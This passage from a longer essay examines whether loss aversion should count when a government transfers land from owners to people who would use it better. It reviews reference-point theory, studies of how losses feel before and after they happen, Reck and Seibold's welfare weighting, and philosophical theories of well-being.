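Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite two experiments, by Buffat and Senn and by Song, in which reference points moved quickly. But we cannot learn from experiments with small sums how long a family takes to stop counting on a farm. Kőszegi and Rabin also distinguished a change in belief from a change in the reference point. Someone who learns five minutes before payment that she will not receive a long-expected $100 believes it immediately, but she still feels the loss when the payment is due. They left open how far back a "recent" expectation can go, so anyone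 who applies the model to land has to judge that for themselves.

A warning may also hurt. In Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, bad news about future consumption hurts more than good news pleases. Suppose an owner was certain of keeping her plot until a letter told her there was an even chance of a taking. If a fall in expectations hurts as much when the news arrives as when the loss happens, she feels a loss of 15 units when she reads the letter and another 15 if the plot is then taken. The total is 30, the same as for a surprise taking. Notice reduces the harm only if distant bad news hurts less, or if she uses the time to prepare. The case is different if she knew about the risk when she bought the plot, because her expectations were never higher.

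The speed of adjustment also matters when a government wants to reverse a transfer. Suppose a court finds that an official wrongly gave a plot to someone with a k of 1.5. Soon afterwards, the former owner still thinks of the plot as hers, so getting it back is worth 40 units to her. The recipient does not yet count on keeping it, so she would lose 30, and the court should return the plot. Once the recipient does count on keeping it, she would lose 60. If people get used to gains faster than they get over losses, the recipient could reach this point while the former owner still feels the loss, which would leave the court little time to correct the mistake.

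### The law creates some of the expectations it protects

Owners' expectations depend partly on the law. One country might never take farmland, while another has often taken it to build roads and canals. Owners in the first would be certain of keeping their land, while those in the second would see an even chance of losing it. With a λ of 2, a transfer with a k of 1.7 would lower total well-being in the first country and raise it in the second. The owners in the first country would be more distressed because they had learned from its law to rely on their holdings. Their distress is a reason not to break the existing rule suddenly, but it does not show that the rule was better to begin with.

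To compare the two rules fairly, we should look at how each would work once people were used to it. Kőszegi and Rabin showed that if people know exactly what will happen and choose the best plan they can keep to, loss aversion affects neither their behaviour nor their welfare. In their model, a family with a 30-year lease on a plot would feel no loss when the lease ended on the agreed date. But if the state took half of all plots at random, the owners who kept theirs would gain 5 units of gain-loss utility and the others would lose 15. Owners would be 5 units worse off on average, even though everyone knew the odds.

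The model therefore supports predictable rules more clearly than strong protection for present owners. If people also measure losses from what they possess, the family will mind leaving even on the agreed date, and the case for letting people stay is stronger.

A country could move from strong protection to fixed leases, but its present owners would be disappointed. Mainly one generation would feel that disappointment, while the benefits of moving land to better uses could last much longer. Whether a government should deliberately lower people's expectations is a further question about welfare.

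The model also assumes that people's expectations are accurate. But an owner may not know that the state plans to build a railway through her garden. She will then feel the full loss, while a better-informed neighbour would feel less. If compensation depended on what owners actually expected, the state would pay more to those who had not looked at the plans.

### Promised transfers

Prospective recipients have expectations too. Suppose a government promises landless families plots on a large estate, then cancels the scheme after they have become certain of receiving them. A family that expected 10 units of use and gets nothing feels a loss of 30, as much as an owner would feel if she lost a plot she was certain of keeping. Under a theory based on possession, the family has only missed a gain.

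If s is the chance the recipient gave to getting the plot, the full test becomes:

k > [1 + p(λ − 1)] / [1 + s(λ − 1)]

With a λ of 2, this becomes k > (1 + p) / (1 + s). If the owner is certain of keeping the plot and the recipient expects nothing, k must exceed 2, but if each sees an even chance of ending up with the plot, k need only exceed 1. Loss aversion therefore favours the owner only if she is more confident of keeping the plot than the recipient is of getting it. These figures apply if both are equally loss averse. Some digital minds might not be loss averse, and such a recipient would lose less from a broken promise.

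In Ericson and Fuster's second experiment, people asked 20 to 30 percent more for a small item when they had a better chance of obtaining it. This gives some support to the idea that people measure losses from what they expect. But a result about small items does not show that cancelling a promise of land is as bad as confiscating land.

The test also creates a problem for anyone who wants to protect every expectation, because an official could justify giving land to people who would make worse use of it simply by promising it to them first. If a government announces a transfer and everyone believes it, p falls to 0 and s rises to 1, so the transfer passes the test with any k above 0.5. To prevent this, we should apply the test before the announcement, when the owner still expects to keep her land and the recipient expects nothing. Officials should not make a promise that fails at that stage,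 but if they do and families rely on it, the families' disappointment counts against breaking it.

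## Do losses hurt more than gains please once they happen?

People choose before they know how an outcome will feel. An owner who expects to be miserable for years after losing her field may turn out to be miserable for a month. *Affective forecasting* (2022), a research review by the Happier Lives Institute, reports that people usually predict correctly whether an event will feel good or bad, but overestimate how strongly they will react. If they overestimate their reactions to losses more than to gains, λ will be larger in choices than in experience, and a government that estimated λ from choices would leave too many holdings alone.

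### Bets that people actually lost

Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, compared predicted feelings with actual ones in two experiments. In the first, about half of the 54 participants played a game with $5 from the researchers, guessing how a computer would rank the four card suits. Each player finished $4 up or $4 down, then rated their happiness every 30 seconds for two minutes. The other participants only watched the computer play and predicted how they would have felt. They expected a loss to lower their happiness more than a win would raise it. Among the players, the winners were no happier than the losers.

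This result may reflect the small stake of $4 more than how people respond to losses in general. If neither winning nor losing $4 changes how people feel by much, we can't tell which has the stronger effect.

In the second experiment, 51 students received $5 and then won another $5 or lost $3 on a coin toss. In a separate group, 16 of 21 people refused this bet. The students predicted that losing $3 would affect them more than winning $5. Those who won felt about as happy as they had predicted, but those who lost felt much better than they had predicted, immediately and ten minutes later. Kermer and colleagues found no evidence that losing had affected people more than winning.

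The students clearly made a forecasting error, since the same people made the predictions and reported the feelings. The evidence that losses and gains felt the same to them is weaker, because the sums differed. If losing $3 feels as strong as winning $5, each dollar lost counts about 1.7 times as much as each dollar gained. That ratio would still be enough to stop a transfer with a k of 1.5.

The researchers also asked 27 of the students what they expected to think about after the bet. Among those who lost, about 42 percent had expected to think about the $2 they still had, and 75 percent did. About 63 percent had expected to think about their disappointment, but only 29 percent did. An owner who gets a good price for her land may console herself in a similar way, but this would be much harder for someone who had lost a farm and received nothing.

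Kermer and colleagues accepted that losing $7,500 might hurt more than winning $10,000 pleases. They thought the loss would still hurt less than people expect, because people also overestimate how unhappy they will be after losing a job.

Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) noted in a review that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to the loss aversion they show when they choose. This is a further reason not to use gambles to identify the owners who would suffer most from a taking.

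### Investors during the financial crisis

Merkle (2020), in *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, studied people with much more at stake. He surveyed customers of a British stockbroker nine times between 2008 and 2010, when many portfolios rose and fell sharply. In each round, investors estimated their returns for the past three months and the next three, and rated each on a seven-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Merkle compared how steeply the ratings fell as losses grew with how steeply they rose as gains grew.

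Merkle found that losses counted about 2.2 times as much as gains for expected returns and about 1.2 times as much for past returns. For past returns, Merkle could not rule out that gains and losses counted equally.

These figures are imprecise. In one typical version of the analysis, the 95 percent interval ran from 1.05 to 3.32 for expected returns and from 0.73 to 1.57 for past returns. The difference between the two ratios was barely statistically significant. Few investors expected to lose money in a given quarter, so the estimate for expected losses depends on the most pessimistic investors, who may also have been the most loss averse.

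Merkle and the bank invited 19,251 investors to take part, and 617 answered at least once, a response rate of about 3 percent. Of the respondents, 93 percent were men. People who can't bear to look at their losses are presumably less likely to answer a survey about them, so the results would understate how much losses hurt. Merkle found no sign that investors dropped out after bad quarters, but that check doesn't cover those who never joined. The low response rate is a smaller problem for the comparison between expected and past returns, because both sets of ratings came from the same group.

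Another problem is that Merkle asked investors to rate their returns, not their feelings, and someone can call a return of −10 percent "bad" without being upset about it. He therefore ran a separate study that also asked about happiness, and found a correlation of 0.76 between the two kinds of answer. In this second sample, the ratio again fell by about half, from 3.99 for expected outcomes to 1.99 for experienced ones, but losses still counted about twice as much as gains after they had happened. Merkle's work is therefore better evidence that people exaggerate the asymmetry in advance than that it disappears afterward.

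Experience seems to make people's predictions more accurate. Investors who correctly answered all four questions on a financial knowledge test had a ratio of 1.26 for expected returns and 1.03 for past ones. The other investors had ratios of 4.31 and 1.32, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Investors who had just had a losing quarter also expected further losses to hurt less, but this effect soon wore off. Most homeowners have never experienced a compulsory purchase, so their predictions may be closer to those of the less knowledgeable investors.

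### When household income rises or falls

Data on household incomes suggest the opposite. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2013) uses data from 28,723 people in Germany who reported their household income and their life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, each year from 2001 to 2009. It measures changes in the natural logarithm of income, so going from €1,000 to €2,000 a month counts the same as going from €2,000 to €4,000. This should remove most of the effect of diminishing marginal utility.

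They found that a rise of one log unit went with an increase of 0.05 standard deviations in life satisfaction, and an equal fall went with a decrease of 0.11. Boyce and colleagues described a log unit as roughly a doubling of income, but it is a factor of about 2.7. If g is the size of the change in log income, their estimates imply, in standard deviations:

change in satisfaction after a gain = 0.053g

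change in satisfaction after a loss = −0.014 − 0.098g

The table converts these into points on the scale from 0 to 10.

| Change in household income | After the gain | After the loss | Loss ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied or divided by 2.72 | +0.094 | −0.198 | 2.1 |
| Doubled or halved | +0.065 | −0.145 | 2.2 |
| Multiplied or divided by 1.1 | +0.009 | −0.041 | 4.6 |

The ratio of about two, which Boyce and colleagues compared with the results of choice experiments, therefore applies only to very large changes in income. The ratio is higher for small changes because, in their model, any fall in income, however small, lowers satisfaction by 0.014 standard deviations.

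All of these effects are small. Halving a family's income goes with a drop of about a seventh of a point out of ten, so an unmeasured cause could produce the whole difference between gains and losses without being very strong. The researchers controlled for changes in employment, health, marriage and several other circumstances. But income might fall because a business is failing, which would worry its owner even if she had plenty of savings. Income might also rise because someone took a more stressful job, which would hide some of the benefit.

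Expectations could also produce the asymmetry. Many people know when a pay rise is coming, while pay cuts tend to be surprises. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a rise that someone was certain of getting brings no gain-loss utility when it arrives. Gains would then seem to matter less than losses in these data even if people felt surprise gains and losses equally strongly.

Boyce and colleagues found a similar pattern among 20,570 people in Britain, using a questionnaire about 12 symptoms of distress. Rises in income brought no measurable relief, while a fall of one log unit went with an increase in distress of 0.03 standard deviations, or about a tenth of one symptom. We can't calculate a ratio of losses to gains from this, because the estimated benefit of a gain was no better than zero.

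The asymmetry also varies with personality. In larger German and British samples, Boyce, Wood and Ferguson's *Individual Differences in Loss Aversion* found that people's conscientiousness predicted how their life satisfaction responded to losses of income compared with gains.

### Recessions and growth

*The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth* (De Neve, Ward and colleagues, 2017) looked for the same pattern in whole economies. In a survey of more than 150 countries, a 10 percent contraction went with a fall of 0.135 standard deviations in how people rated their lives. A 10 percent expansion went with a rise of only 0.023, too small to distinguish from zero. In 15 European countries between 1973 and 2013, contractions mattered about six times as much as expansions of the same size.

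The asymmetry was weaker in the United States. In a survey of 2.3 million Americans, contractions affected well-being about one and a half times as much as expansions, although the difference grew when the researchers also accounted for the previous quarter. Their summary that well-being is more than twice as sensitive to contractions as to expansions doesn't fit the simpler American estimate.

The survey of 150 countries also asked people how they had felt the day before. In years when the economy shrank, more people reported worry and stress, and fewer reported happiness and enjoyment. Growth made no clear difference to any of the four. These answers are useful because someone rating her whole life may be assessing her finances rather than reporting how she feels. But the links between national income and daily emotions are weak. Using the same poll, *Economic development and emotional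 well-being* reports a correlation of −0.11 between changes in national income and changes in stress, and almost no correlation between changes in national income and changes in enjoyment.

A recession also differs from a personal loss of the same percentage. A 2 percent contraction leaves many families' incomes unchanged but puts some people out of work, which tends to harm them more than the lost wages alone would. When De Neve and colleagues allowed for unemployment, the estimated effect of contractions in Europe fell by about a third.

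Some of the rest may come from fear among people who have lost nothing so far. If we used these results to set λ, we could count that fear twice, because the test k > λ + d already includes onlookers' reactions. De Neve and colleagues left open whether contractions cause the drop in well-being.

### What a rating scale can hide

Studies that ask people to rate their feelings have produced mixed results. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) cites some in which losses had more impact than gains, some in which the two had similar impact, and some in which gains had more.

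In *Comparing Gains and Losses*, McGraw, Larsen and colleagues (2010) argued that much of the conflict between findings comes from the rating scales. When people imagined winning or losing $200 and rated each outcome on a scale from negative to positive feelings, the two ratings were almost equally far from the middle. But when the task encouraged people to compare the gain with the loss, the loss had the stronger effect.

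Their explanation is that people normally compare losses with other losses and gains with other gains. Someone might call losing $200 only "quite bad" because she compares it with losing her job, and winning $200 only "quite good" because she compares it with winning a car. Similar answers don't show that the feelings are equally strong, just as a day described as "warm" in January is not as hot as one described as "warm" in July.

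Asking people to compare the two directly also has a drawback. Someone asked whether losing or winning $200 would feel stronger may rely on the general belief that losses are worse, which could be the same mistaken belief that leads her to refuse bets.

How people feel beforehand also affects the comparison between gains and losses. Mellers and colleagues (2021) argued that accounting for this starting mood can reconcile findings of loss aversion with findings that gains matter more. Suppose someone in a good mood rates her feelings at +1 before a bet, and would rate them at +4 if she won and −3 if she lost. Winning would raise her mood by 3 points and losing would lower it by 4, so the loss has the larger effect. The gain seems to matter more if we compare only the size of the final ratings, 4 and 3.

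Kermer and colleagues avoided this last problem by subtracting each person's initial mood. Their scales could still have hidden some of the asymmetry. But people's predictions on the same scales did show an asymmetry, so a badly designed scale can't easily explain why those who lost felt better than they had expected. The same is true of Merkle's investors. Both studies are therefore more reliable on the direction of the forecasting error than on the exact ratio of felt pain to pleasure.

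The life-satisfaction scale could have the opposite fault. The average answer in the German data was 6.9 out of 10, so people had about twice as much room to move down as up, and someone who already answered 10 could not report a gain.

The size of the outcome also matters. *When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses* reported three experiments in which gains outweighed losses when the outcomes were small, possibly because people find small losses easy to dismiss. Kermer and colleagues used bets of a few dollars, and losses that small may be the least likely to hurt more than equal gains please.

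In eight studies with 4,999 people, Voichek and Novemsky's *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast* found that what people compare an outcome with affects their feelings more when the outcome is bad than when it is good. This was true both of the feelings people predicted and of those they experienced. A farmer who loses one field may feel much less bad if her neighbours have lost their whole farms. If so, there may be no single ratio of felt loss to felt gain for a government to use.

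### Losing savings or a home

Losing a home, or most of what a family owns, is far more serious than a bad quarter on the stock market. In a paper published in 2018, Pool and colleagues studied 8,714 Americans who were in their fifties, on average, when the study began. Over the next 20 years, 2,430 of them lost at least three-quarters of their net worth within two years. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that these people were 50 percent more likely to die during a given period than people who had kept their wealth.

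This doesn't show that the loss itself harmed them. People who had no wealth at the start of the study were 67 percent more likely to die than those who kept theirs. Having no wealth therefore seems at least as dangerous as losing it, which suggests that much of the harm comes from what people can no longer afford. In the welfare argument, that would be a loss of consumption utility, which k already accounts for. Illness can also use up a family's savings before it kills someone, and the researchers could adjust for this only imperfectly.

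An owner forced to sell her house at the market price keeps her wealth but loses the house. Nadler and Diamond (2008) asked people about imaginary sales of this kind, after the US Supreme Court allowed a city to take homes for economic development. They varied what the land would be used for and how long the family had owned the house. Whether people thought the taking was just depended more on the owner's attachment to the house than on the purpose of the taking.

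This shows what people object to, and it fits the idea that some homes are harder to give up than others. But the participants were judging an imagined situation. If people overestimate how upset they will be about losing $3, they may also overestimate how long a family will grieve for a house.

Stern, a law professor, made a similar point in *Residential Protectionism and the Legal Mythology of Home* (2009). She reviewed psychological research and found little evidence that people need to keep a particular home to flourish, or that moving usually does them lasting harm. In her view, relationships matter more. However, most people who move have chosen to, so their experience is an uncertain guide to forced moves. When Boston cleared its West End in the late 1950s, the psychologist Marc Fried interviewed former residents and found that many were still grieving for their old neighbourhood about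 two years later. They had lost their neighbours as well as their houses, so Fried's findings are compatible with Stern's view that relationships matter more than the home itself.

To estimate a ratio for sums this large, we also need to know how much people enjoy large gains. Lotteries provide some of the best evidence, because chance decides who wins. In 1978, Brickman and colleagues compared 22 winners with 22 people from the same area and found that the winners were not significantly happier, but the sample was very small.

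Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed a much larger group of Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not won, and the difference did not fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. So large gains can do lasting good, at least to how people judge their lives overall. But we cannot compare these gains with losses measured in the same way, because no lottery takes a house or life savings from people chosen at random.

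### How long the feelings last

A severe pain that ends within a month may do less harm than a mild one that lasts for decades. Suppose a plot of land would give its owner 10 units of use a year for 30 years, or 300 units in all. If the state takes it, she loses this use, and in the first year she also suffers 10 units of gain-loss disutility from comparing her life with the one she had. The ratio of her full loss to the lost use is therefore 2 in that year. The table shows this ratio over all 30 years, depending on what share of the extra pain persists from each year to the next. If the recipient gains only the use of the land, k must exceed this ratio for the transfer to raise total well-being.

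| Share of the pain that persists each year | Total extra pain | Ratio over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 20 | 1.07 |
| 90% | 96 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 300 | 2.00 |

If half of the pain fades each year, almost any recipient who would make better use of the land should have it, but if none of it fades, the recipient needs to get twice as much from the land as the owner did. An owner whose pain will fade and one whose pain won't might give identical answers in the week after the taking. Kermer and colleagues followed people for two minutes in one experiment and about ten in the other, so their results are very little evidence of how fast the pain of losing a home fades.

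People may also get used to what they gain. The recipient might be delighted with a larger garden in the first summer and hardly notice it by the fifth, while the former owner gets used to living without it. If the benefit of the garden and the pain of losing it faded at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 2. Adaptation weakens the case for leaving holdings alone only if the pain of the loss fades faster than the benefits of use. That seems more likely for water or farmland, which can feed a family every year, than for a pleasant view.

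Evidence on how people adapt to money is mixed. Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2010) found in German data that people adapted to changes in income within about four years, but found no clear sign that they adapted to changes in status. But the Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied a decade or more after winning.

*Adaptation and loss aversion in the relationship between national income and well-being* attributes the Easterlin paradox to adaptation. The paradox is that richer people tend to be happier than poorer people at any one time, but long periods of economic growth do not seem to make countries much happier. The paper also treats contractions separately, because averaging over good and bad years would hide their effects.

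If people adapt to gains but not to losses, the asymmetry will grow over time. Suppose the recipient gets 15 units from the plot in the first year and her benefit halves every year, so that her total gain is only about 30 units. An owner who never got used to the loss would lose 20 units a year, or 600 over the 30 years. A difference in how fast people adapt could therefore matter much more than whether losses initially hurt 1.2 or 2.2 times as much as gains please.

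A government can also influence how long the pain lasts. If it must clear a street, it could rehouse the residents near one another and give them time to choose their new homes. If Stern is right about the importance of relationships, this might help them more than a payment above the market price, and it would lower the k needed to justify the project.

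## Should a welfare calculation count loss aversion or treat it as a mistake?

People often expect losses to hurt more than they do. If an owner refuses to give up her land for less than twice what its use is worth to her, officials who know this could respect her preference or treat it as a mistake about her own interests. Economists have mostly avoided choosing between these views. In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2023) represent the disagreement with the symbol π and ask which policies depend on it.

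### What π does to the transfer test

Reck and Seibold's measure of a person's welfare is:

welfare = consumption utility + π × gain-loss utility

The weight π on gain-loss utility is 1 if loss aversion is a genuine preference and 0 if it is a bias, in which case only consumption utility counts. The person makes the same choices either way, so we cannot infer π from her choices. Reck and Seibold treat setting π as a value judgement for the policymaker.

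They did not write about takings, but we can use π to illustrate what is at stake. Let δ be the extra weight that an owner's choices give to a loss, so that δ = λ − 1. If she loses c units of consumption utility, her full loss is c + πδc, while the recipient gains kc. The transfer raises total well-being if:

k > 1 + πδ

With a δ of 1, k must exceed 2 if loss aversion is a genuine preference but only 1 if it is a bias. Two officials who agree about everything the owner would do could therefore still disagree about a transfer with a k of 1.5.

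An official who can't decide between the two views might give each a 50 percent chance of being right. The average change in well-being is then positive when k is above 1.5. But this treats uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, and Reck and Seibold allowed π to be only 0 or 1.

### Why lower expectations help on either view

Some policies raise welfare whichever value of π is correct. Reck and Seibold analyzed what they call simple loss aversion, in which people suffer when they have less than their reference point but get no extra pleasure from having more. They showed that lowering the reference point in this case never reduces a person's welfare and often increases it, whether π is 1 or 0.

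Suppose a farmer can buy or sell land at $10,000 an acre. An additional acre is worth almost $20,000 to her when she has hardly any land, and $1,000 less for each acre she already holds. Without loss aversion, she would hold 10 acres, because at that point a little more land is worth exactly its price. Now suppose her reference point is the amount of land she grew up expecting to have, and she chooses as if she lost an extra $4,000 for each acre she falls short of it. The table shows how far she ends up below the best possible outcome for different reference points.

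| Acres she expected | Acres she holds | Shortfall if π is 0 | Shortfall if π is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | $8,000 | $32,000 |
| 18 | 14 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| 12 | 12 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 10 or fewer | 10 | $0 | $0 |

If she had expected 18 acres instead of 20, she would still hold 14, but she would be disappointed about four missing acres instead of six. This direct route matters only if π is 1, because otherwise the disappointment does not count.

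If she had expected 10 acres instead of 12, she would hold two fewer acres. If loss aversion is a bias, this makes her $2,000 better off, because those acres were worth less to her than their price. Reck and Seibold call this the behavioural route. If loss aversion is a genuine preference, she is also $2,000 better off, because she can do without the two acres and not miss them.

When π is 1, the farmer is already choosing what is best for her, so holding slightly more or less land generally has almost no effect on her welfare. When π is 0, she is choosing badly, and anything that moves her towards 10 acres helps.

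When the state takes an owner's land, she has no such choice to improve. A lower expectation reduces the harm of the taking if π is 1 and makes no difference if π is 0.

### Retirement at 65

Reck and Seibold applied their theory to German workers born in 1946, whose normal retirement age was 65. About 30 times as many of them retired in the month they reached that age as the pattern at other ages would predict. The pension starts to grow faster at that point for anyone who keeps working, so money does not explain the spike. Reck and Seibold concluded that workers treat 65 as a reference point and experience working beyond it as a loss of leisure. Raising the normal age therefore reduces the leisure they expect.

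The table shows Reck and Seibold's simulations of raising the normal retirement age to 66, with and without the cut in benefits that would usually come with it. The table also includes an increase in the reward for working past the normal age, from 6 to about 10.4 percent of the pension per year. Each reform delays retirement by four and a half months on average. The amounts are in euros per worker.

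| Reform | Effect on workers (π = 0) | Effect on workers (π = 1) | Effect on pension system | Total (π = 0) | Total (π = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal age 66, no benefit cut | +1,280 | +2,391 | +6,358 | +7,638 | +8,749 |
| Normal age 66, with benefit cut | −2,379 | −1,268 | +10,017 | +7,638 | +8,749 |
| Larger reward for late retirement | +9,960 | +1,217 | −1,741 | +8,219 | −523 |

Raising the normal retirement age increases total welfare whether we count loss aversion or treat it as a mistake. But most of the gain goes to the pension system, and workers lose if their benefits fall. The total does not show this because it counts a euro equally whoever receives it.

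The larger reward, by contrast, raises total welfare only if loss aversion is a bias. In that case, people were retiring too early, the reward corrects their mistake, and the best reward would be 20.4 percent. If loss aversion is a genuine preference, the reward pays people to do something they really dislike, and the best level is 7.8 percent. A compulsory transfer of land is more like the reward than like the change in the normal retirement age. It changes what people have without changing their expectations, so we have to make a judgement about π.

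### When the result fails

Taken literally, the simple model implies that the government should raise the normal retirement age as far as it can. Reck and Seibold did not recommend this, and they doubted that anyone would accept 80 as a normal age to retire. In the published version, *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (Reck and Seibold, 2026), they claim benefits only for "local increases".

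The result can also fail if people have more than one reference point. Workers may compare both their leisure and their income with what they would have if they retired at the normal age. If the normal age rises to 66, someone who retires at 64 falls further below the normal income. Reck and Seibold estimated that about 13 percent of those who retired exactly at 65 had delayed retirement to reach the normal income. Allowing for this second reference point reduces the reform's total gain from €8,749 to €2,713 if π is 1, and barely changes it if π is 0.

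If loss aversion is treated as a genuine preference, the reform would lower total welfare if the share were above 18 percent; if it is treated as a bias, the threshold is 40 percent. Between these figures, the two views disagree about raising the normal age to 66, although both could favour a smaller increase if the share were below 29 percent. The same could happen with property if the government told owners to expect less land but more compensation, because their reference point for money would rise as the one for land fell.

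People might also undervalue gains instead of overvaluing losses. The farmer who expected 12 acres would make the same choices, but holding 12 acres could be right for her, and a farmer who expected only 10 might not buy land that would benefit her. A higher reference point would then raise welfare. Reck and Seibold thought that brain studies favour loss aversion over this explanation.

Another exception arises if each further loss matters less than the last, as in the 1992 value function. Reck and Seibold's *Supplemental Appendix for “The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence”* shows that an extremely high reference point can then be ideal if loss aversion is a bias. A farmer who had expected 1,000 acres would feel barely more loss with 10 acres than with 14, so she would choose between them almost as sensibly as someone with no loss aversion. But if loss aversion is a genuine preference,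 falling so far short of her reference point would make her miserable. Reck and Seibold set this case aside because they saw little evidence for it in choices without risk.

People may enjoy exceeding their expectations. If this pleasure counts towards welfare, people are best off with the lowest possible expectation, which is to own nothing. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory rules this out by requiring people's expectations to match what will happen to them.

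### Protecting expectations or forming modest ones

The case for protecting owners' present expectations depends on π, but the case for forming modest expectations from the start mostly does not. Suppose a government is issuing irrigation permits and knows it will have to reassign some of them every ten years. It could call the permits permanent or announce the reviews at the outset. If loss aversion is a genuine preference, announcing the reviews will reduce the suffering of farmers who lose permits. If it is a bias, the announcement will make farmers less likely to hold on to water they could profitably sell.

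However, expectations also help people plan. A farmer who thinks she may lose her water in ten years might not plant an orchard that takes eight years to bear much fruit. Losing that fruit reduces consumption utility, so it counts whatever the value of π. In Reck and Seibold's theory, a lower reference point changes only what a person compares her situation with, but real uncertainty about property can also make her use the property less well.

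Lowering expectations that people already have is also harder to defend. Reck and Seibold compared welfare under two reference points but left out the move from one to the other, when the bad news may itself hurt. Their result therefore supports setting honest terms for new permits more strongly than changing the terms of old ones.

### What theories of well-being count

To choose a value for π, we need a view about what makes a life go well. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, and each treats an owner's loss aversion differently.

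According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain ultimately matter. A hedonist would therefore ask how bad the owner will feel, and would treat her asking price only as evidence of that. In Merkle's second sample, for instance, about two-thirds of the extra weight on losses disappeared once the losses had happened. If the same were true of an owner with a δ of 1, k would need to exceed only about 1.33.

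Hedonists count feelings even when they are unreasonable. A man with an irrational fear of dogs suffers when he meets one, and an owner may grieve over losing a parking space while knowing that her grief is absurd. Loss aversion can therefore be a mistake and still cause pain that counts, so it is misleading to set π to 0 merely because a preference is irrational. By the same reasoning, if the state emptied a bank account that its owner had forgotten, a hedonist would count only the enjoyment the owner would have got from spending the money.

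According to desire theories, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. On the simplest version, an owner who strongly wants to keep her field is worse off without it, however she ends up feeling, so π is 1. Many philosophers add that a desire counts only if the person would still have it if she were accurately informed and had thought carefully.

Some loss-averse preferences clearly fail this test. *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (Colombo 2018) describes Kahneman and Tversky's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72 percent of people chose to save 200 for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble. Someone who made both choices would have to give one up on seeing that the options were identical.

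An owner's attachment to her field is different, because having farmed it for 20 years and never having farmed it are different facts, not two descriptions of the same fact. She could know that she will probably feel better within months of losing the field and still want to keep it. Her neighbour, told the same about his own field, might no longer want to keep it. On this version of the theory, π could be 1 for her and 0 for him.

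Desire theorists also have to decide when a desire counts. The owner wants the field on the day the state takes it, but five years later she may not. Quick adaptation makes the taking less harmful if only her later desires count, but not if the desires she had when the state took it count.

On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as friendship, health and control over their own lives. The field matters for what it contributes to these goods. If a farmer works it with her brothers and makes her own decisions about it, losing it could damage several parts of her life. If she rents out an identical field through an agent, losing it would deprive her of little more than the rent, however high a price she would ask for it. The test therefore leaves out δ and counts the goods that the field supports in c, along with its other uses.

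Recipients can benefit from these goods too. If a secure home is good for the family that has one, it would also be good for a family without one. An objective-list theorist needs a further reason to favour the present holder, such as the friendships and projects that the holder has already built around the place and that a newcomer has not yet begun.

Objective-list theorists may also be uneasy about modest expectations. The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring welfare by happiness or desire, arguing that people who have long been poor learn to want very little. Teaching tenants to expect eviction might spare them disappointment, but they would still lack a secure home.

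### The reversal test

Someone who opposes a transfer may simply prefer things as they are. In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this status quo bias. If a person thinks changing something in one direction would be bad, we ask whether she thinks changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If she says yes, she should explain why the present level is better than a higher or lower one. If she can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

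Suppose a valley's old and newer farms each have some water, and another share would give the old farms 10 units of use or the newer farms 15. An official opposes moving a share from the old farms to the newer ones, and she would also oppose moving one the other way. If δ and π are both 1, losses count double, and she can justify both positions. In the first transfer, the newer farms would gain 15 units and the old farms would lose 20. In the second, the old farms would gain 10 and the newer farms would lose 30.

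If π is 0, the first transfer raises total well-being by 5 units and the second lowers it by 5. An official who regards loss aversion as a bias therefore needs another reason to reject the first transfer, such as the cost of building new channels. Bostrom and Ord accepted that the burdens of a transition can justify leaving things alone, but pointed out that the benefits of a change may last much longer. If gain-loss utility counts only because losses hurt for a while, it is one of these transitional burdens.

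The reversal test makes it harder to treat loss aversion as a mistake in theory while letting it decide every practical case, but the test does not determine the value of π.

### Are intuitions against harming people a form of loss aversion?

Most people would probably say it is wrong to take someone's land just because a neighbour could make better use of it. If loss aversion produces this intuition, defenders of present holdings cannot use it as further evidence that losses deserve extra weight.

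Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, raised this kind of doubt about two cases discussed by the philosopher Warren Quinn. In one, you can save either five people who are drowning or one person who is drowning somewhere else. In the other, you can reach the five only by driving over a man who is trapped on the road. Most people think you may leave the one person to drown but may not run over the trapped man. Quinn took this as support for the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

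Horowitz argued that prospect theory could explain the judgements instead. In the drowning case, we treat the single person as already lost, so we count rescuing him as a gain. In the road case, we treat the trapped man as alive and safe, so we count his death as a loss. If losses weigh more than gains, killing him will seem worse than failing to rescue the other person, even if no moral principle distinguishes them. Horowitz concluded that people's reactions to such cases may not be moral judgements.

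The same reasoning could apply to land. Taking a field from a farmer seems worse than refusing to give her one, perhaps only because we think of the first field as hers.

Kamm (1998), in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, asked whether results from cognitive psychology are relevant to philosophers' questions about morality. Kamm (2007), in *Intricate Ethics*, recognized that Kahneman's work could be used to argue that the moral distinctions philosophers draw reduce to a suspect distinction between losing and not gaining. According to Colombo, she replied that harming and allowing harm do not correspond to losses and missed gains, and that a change of wording does not affect how we classify harm in the way that it affects what we see as a loss.

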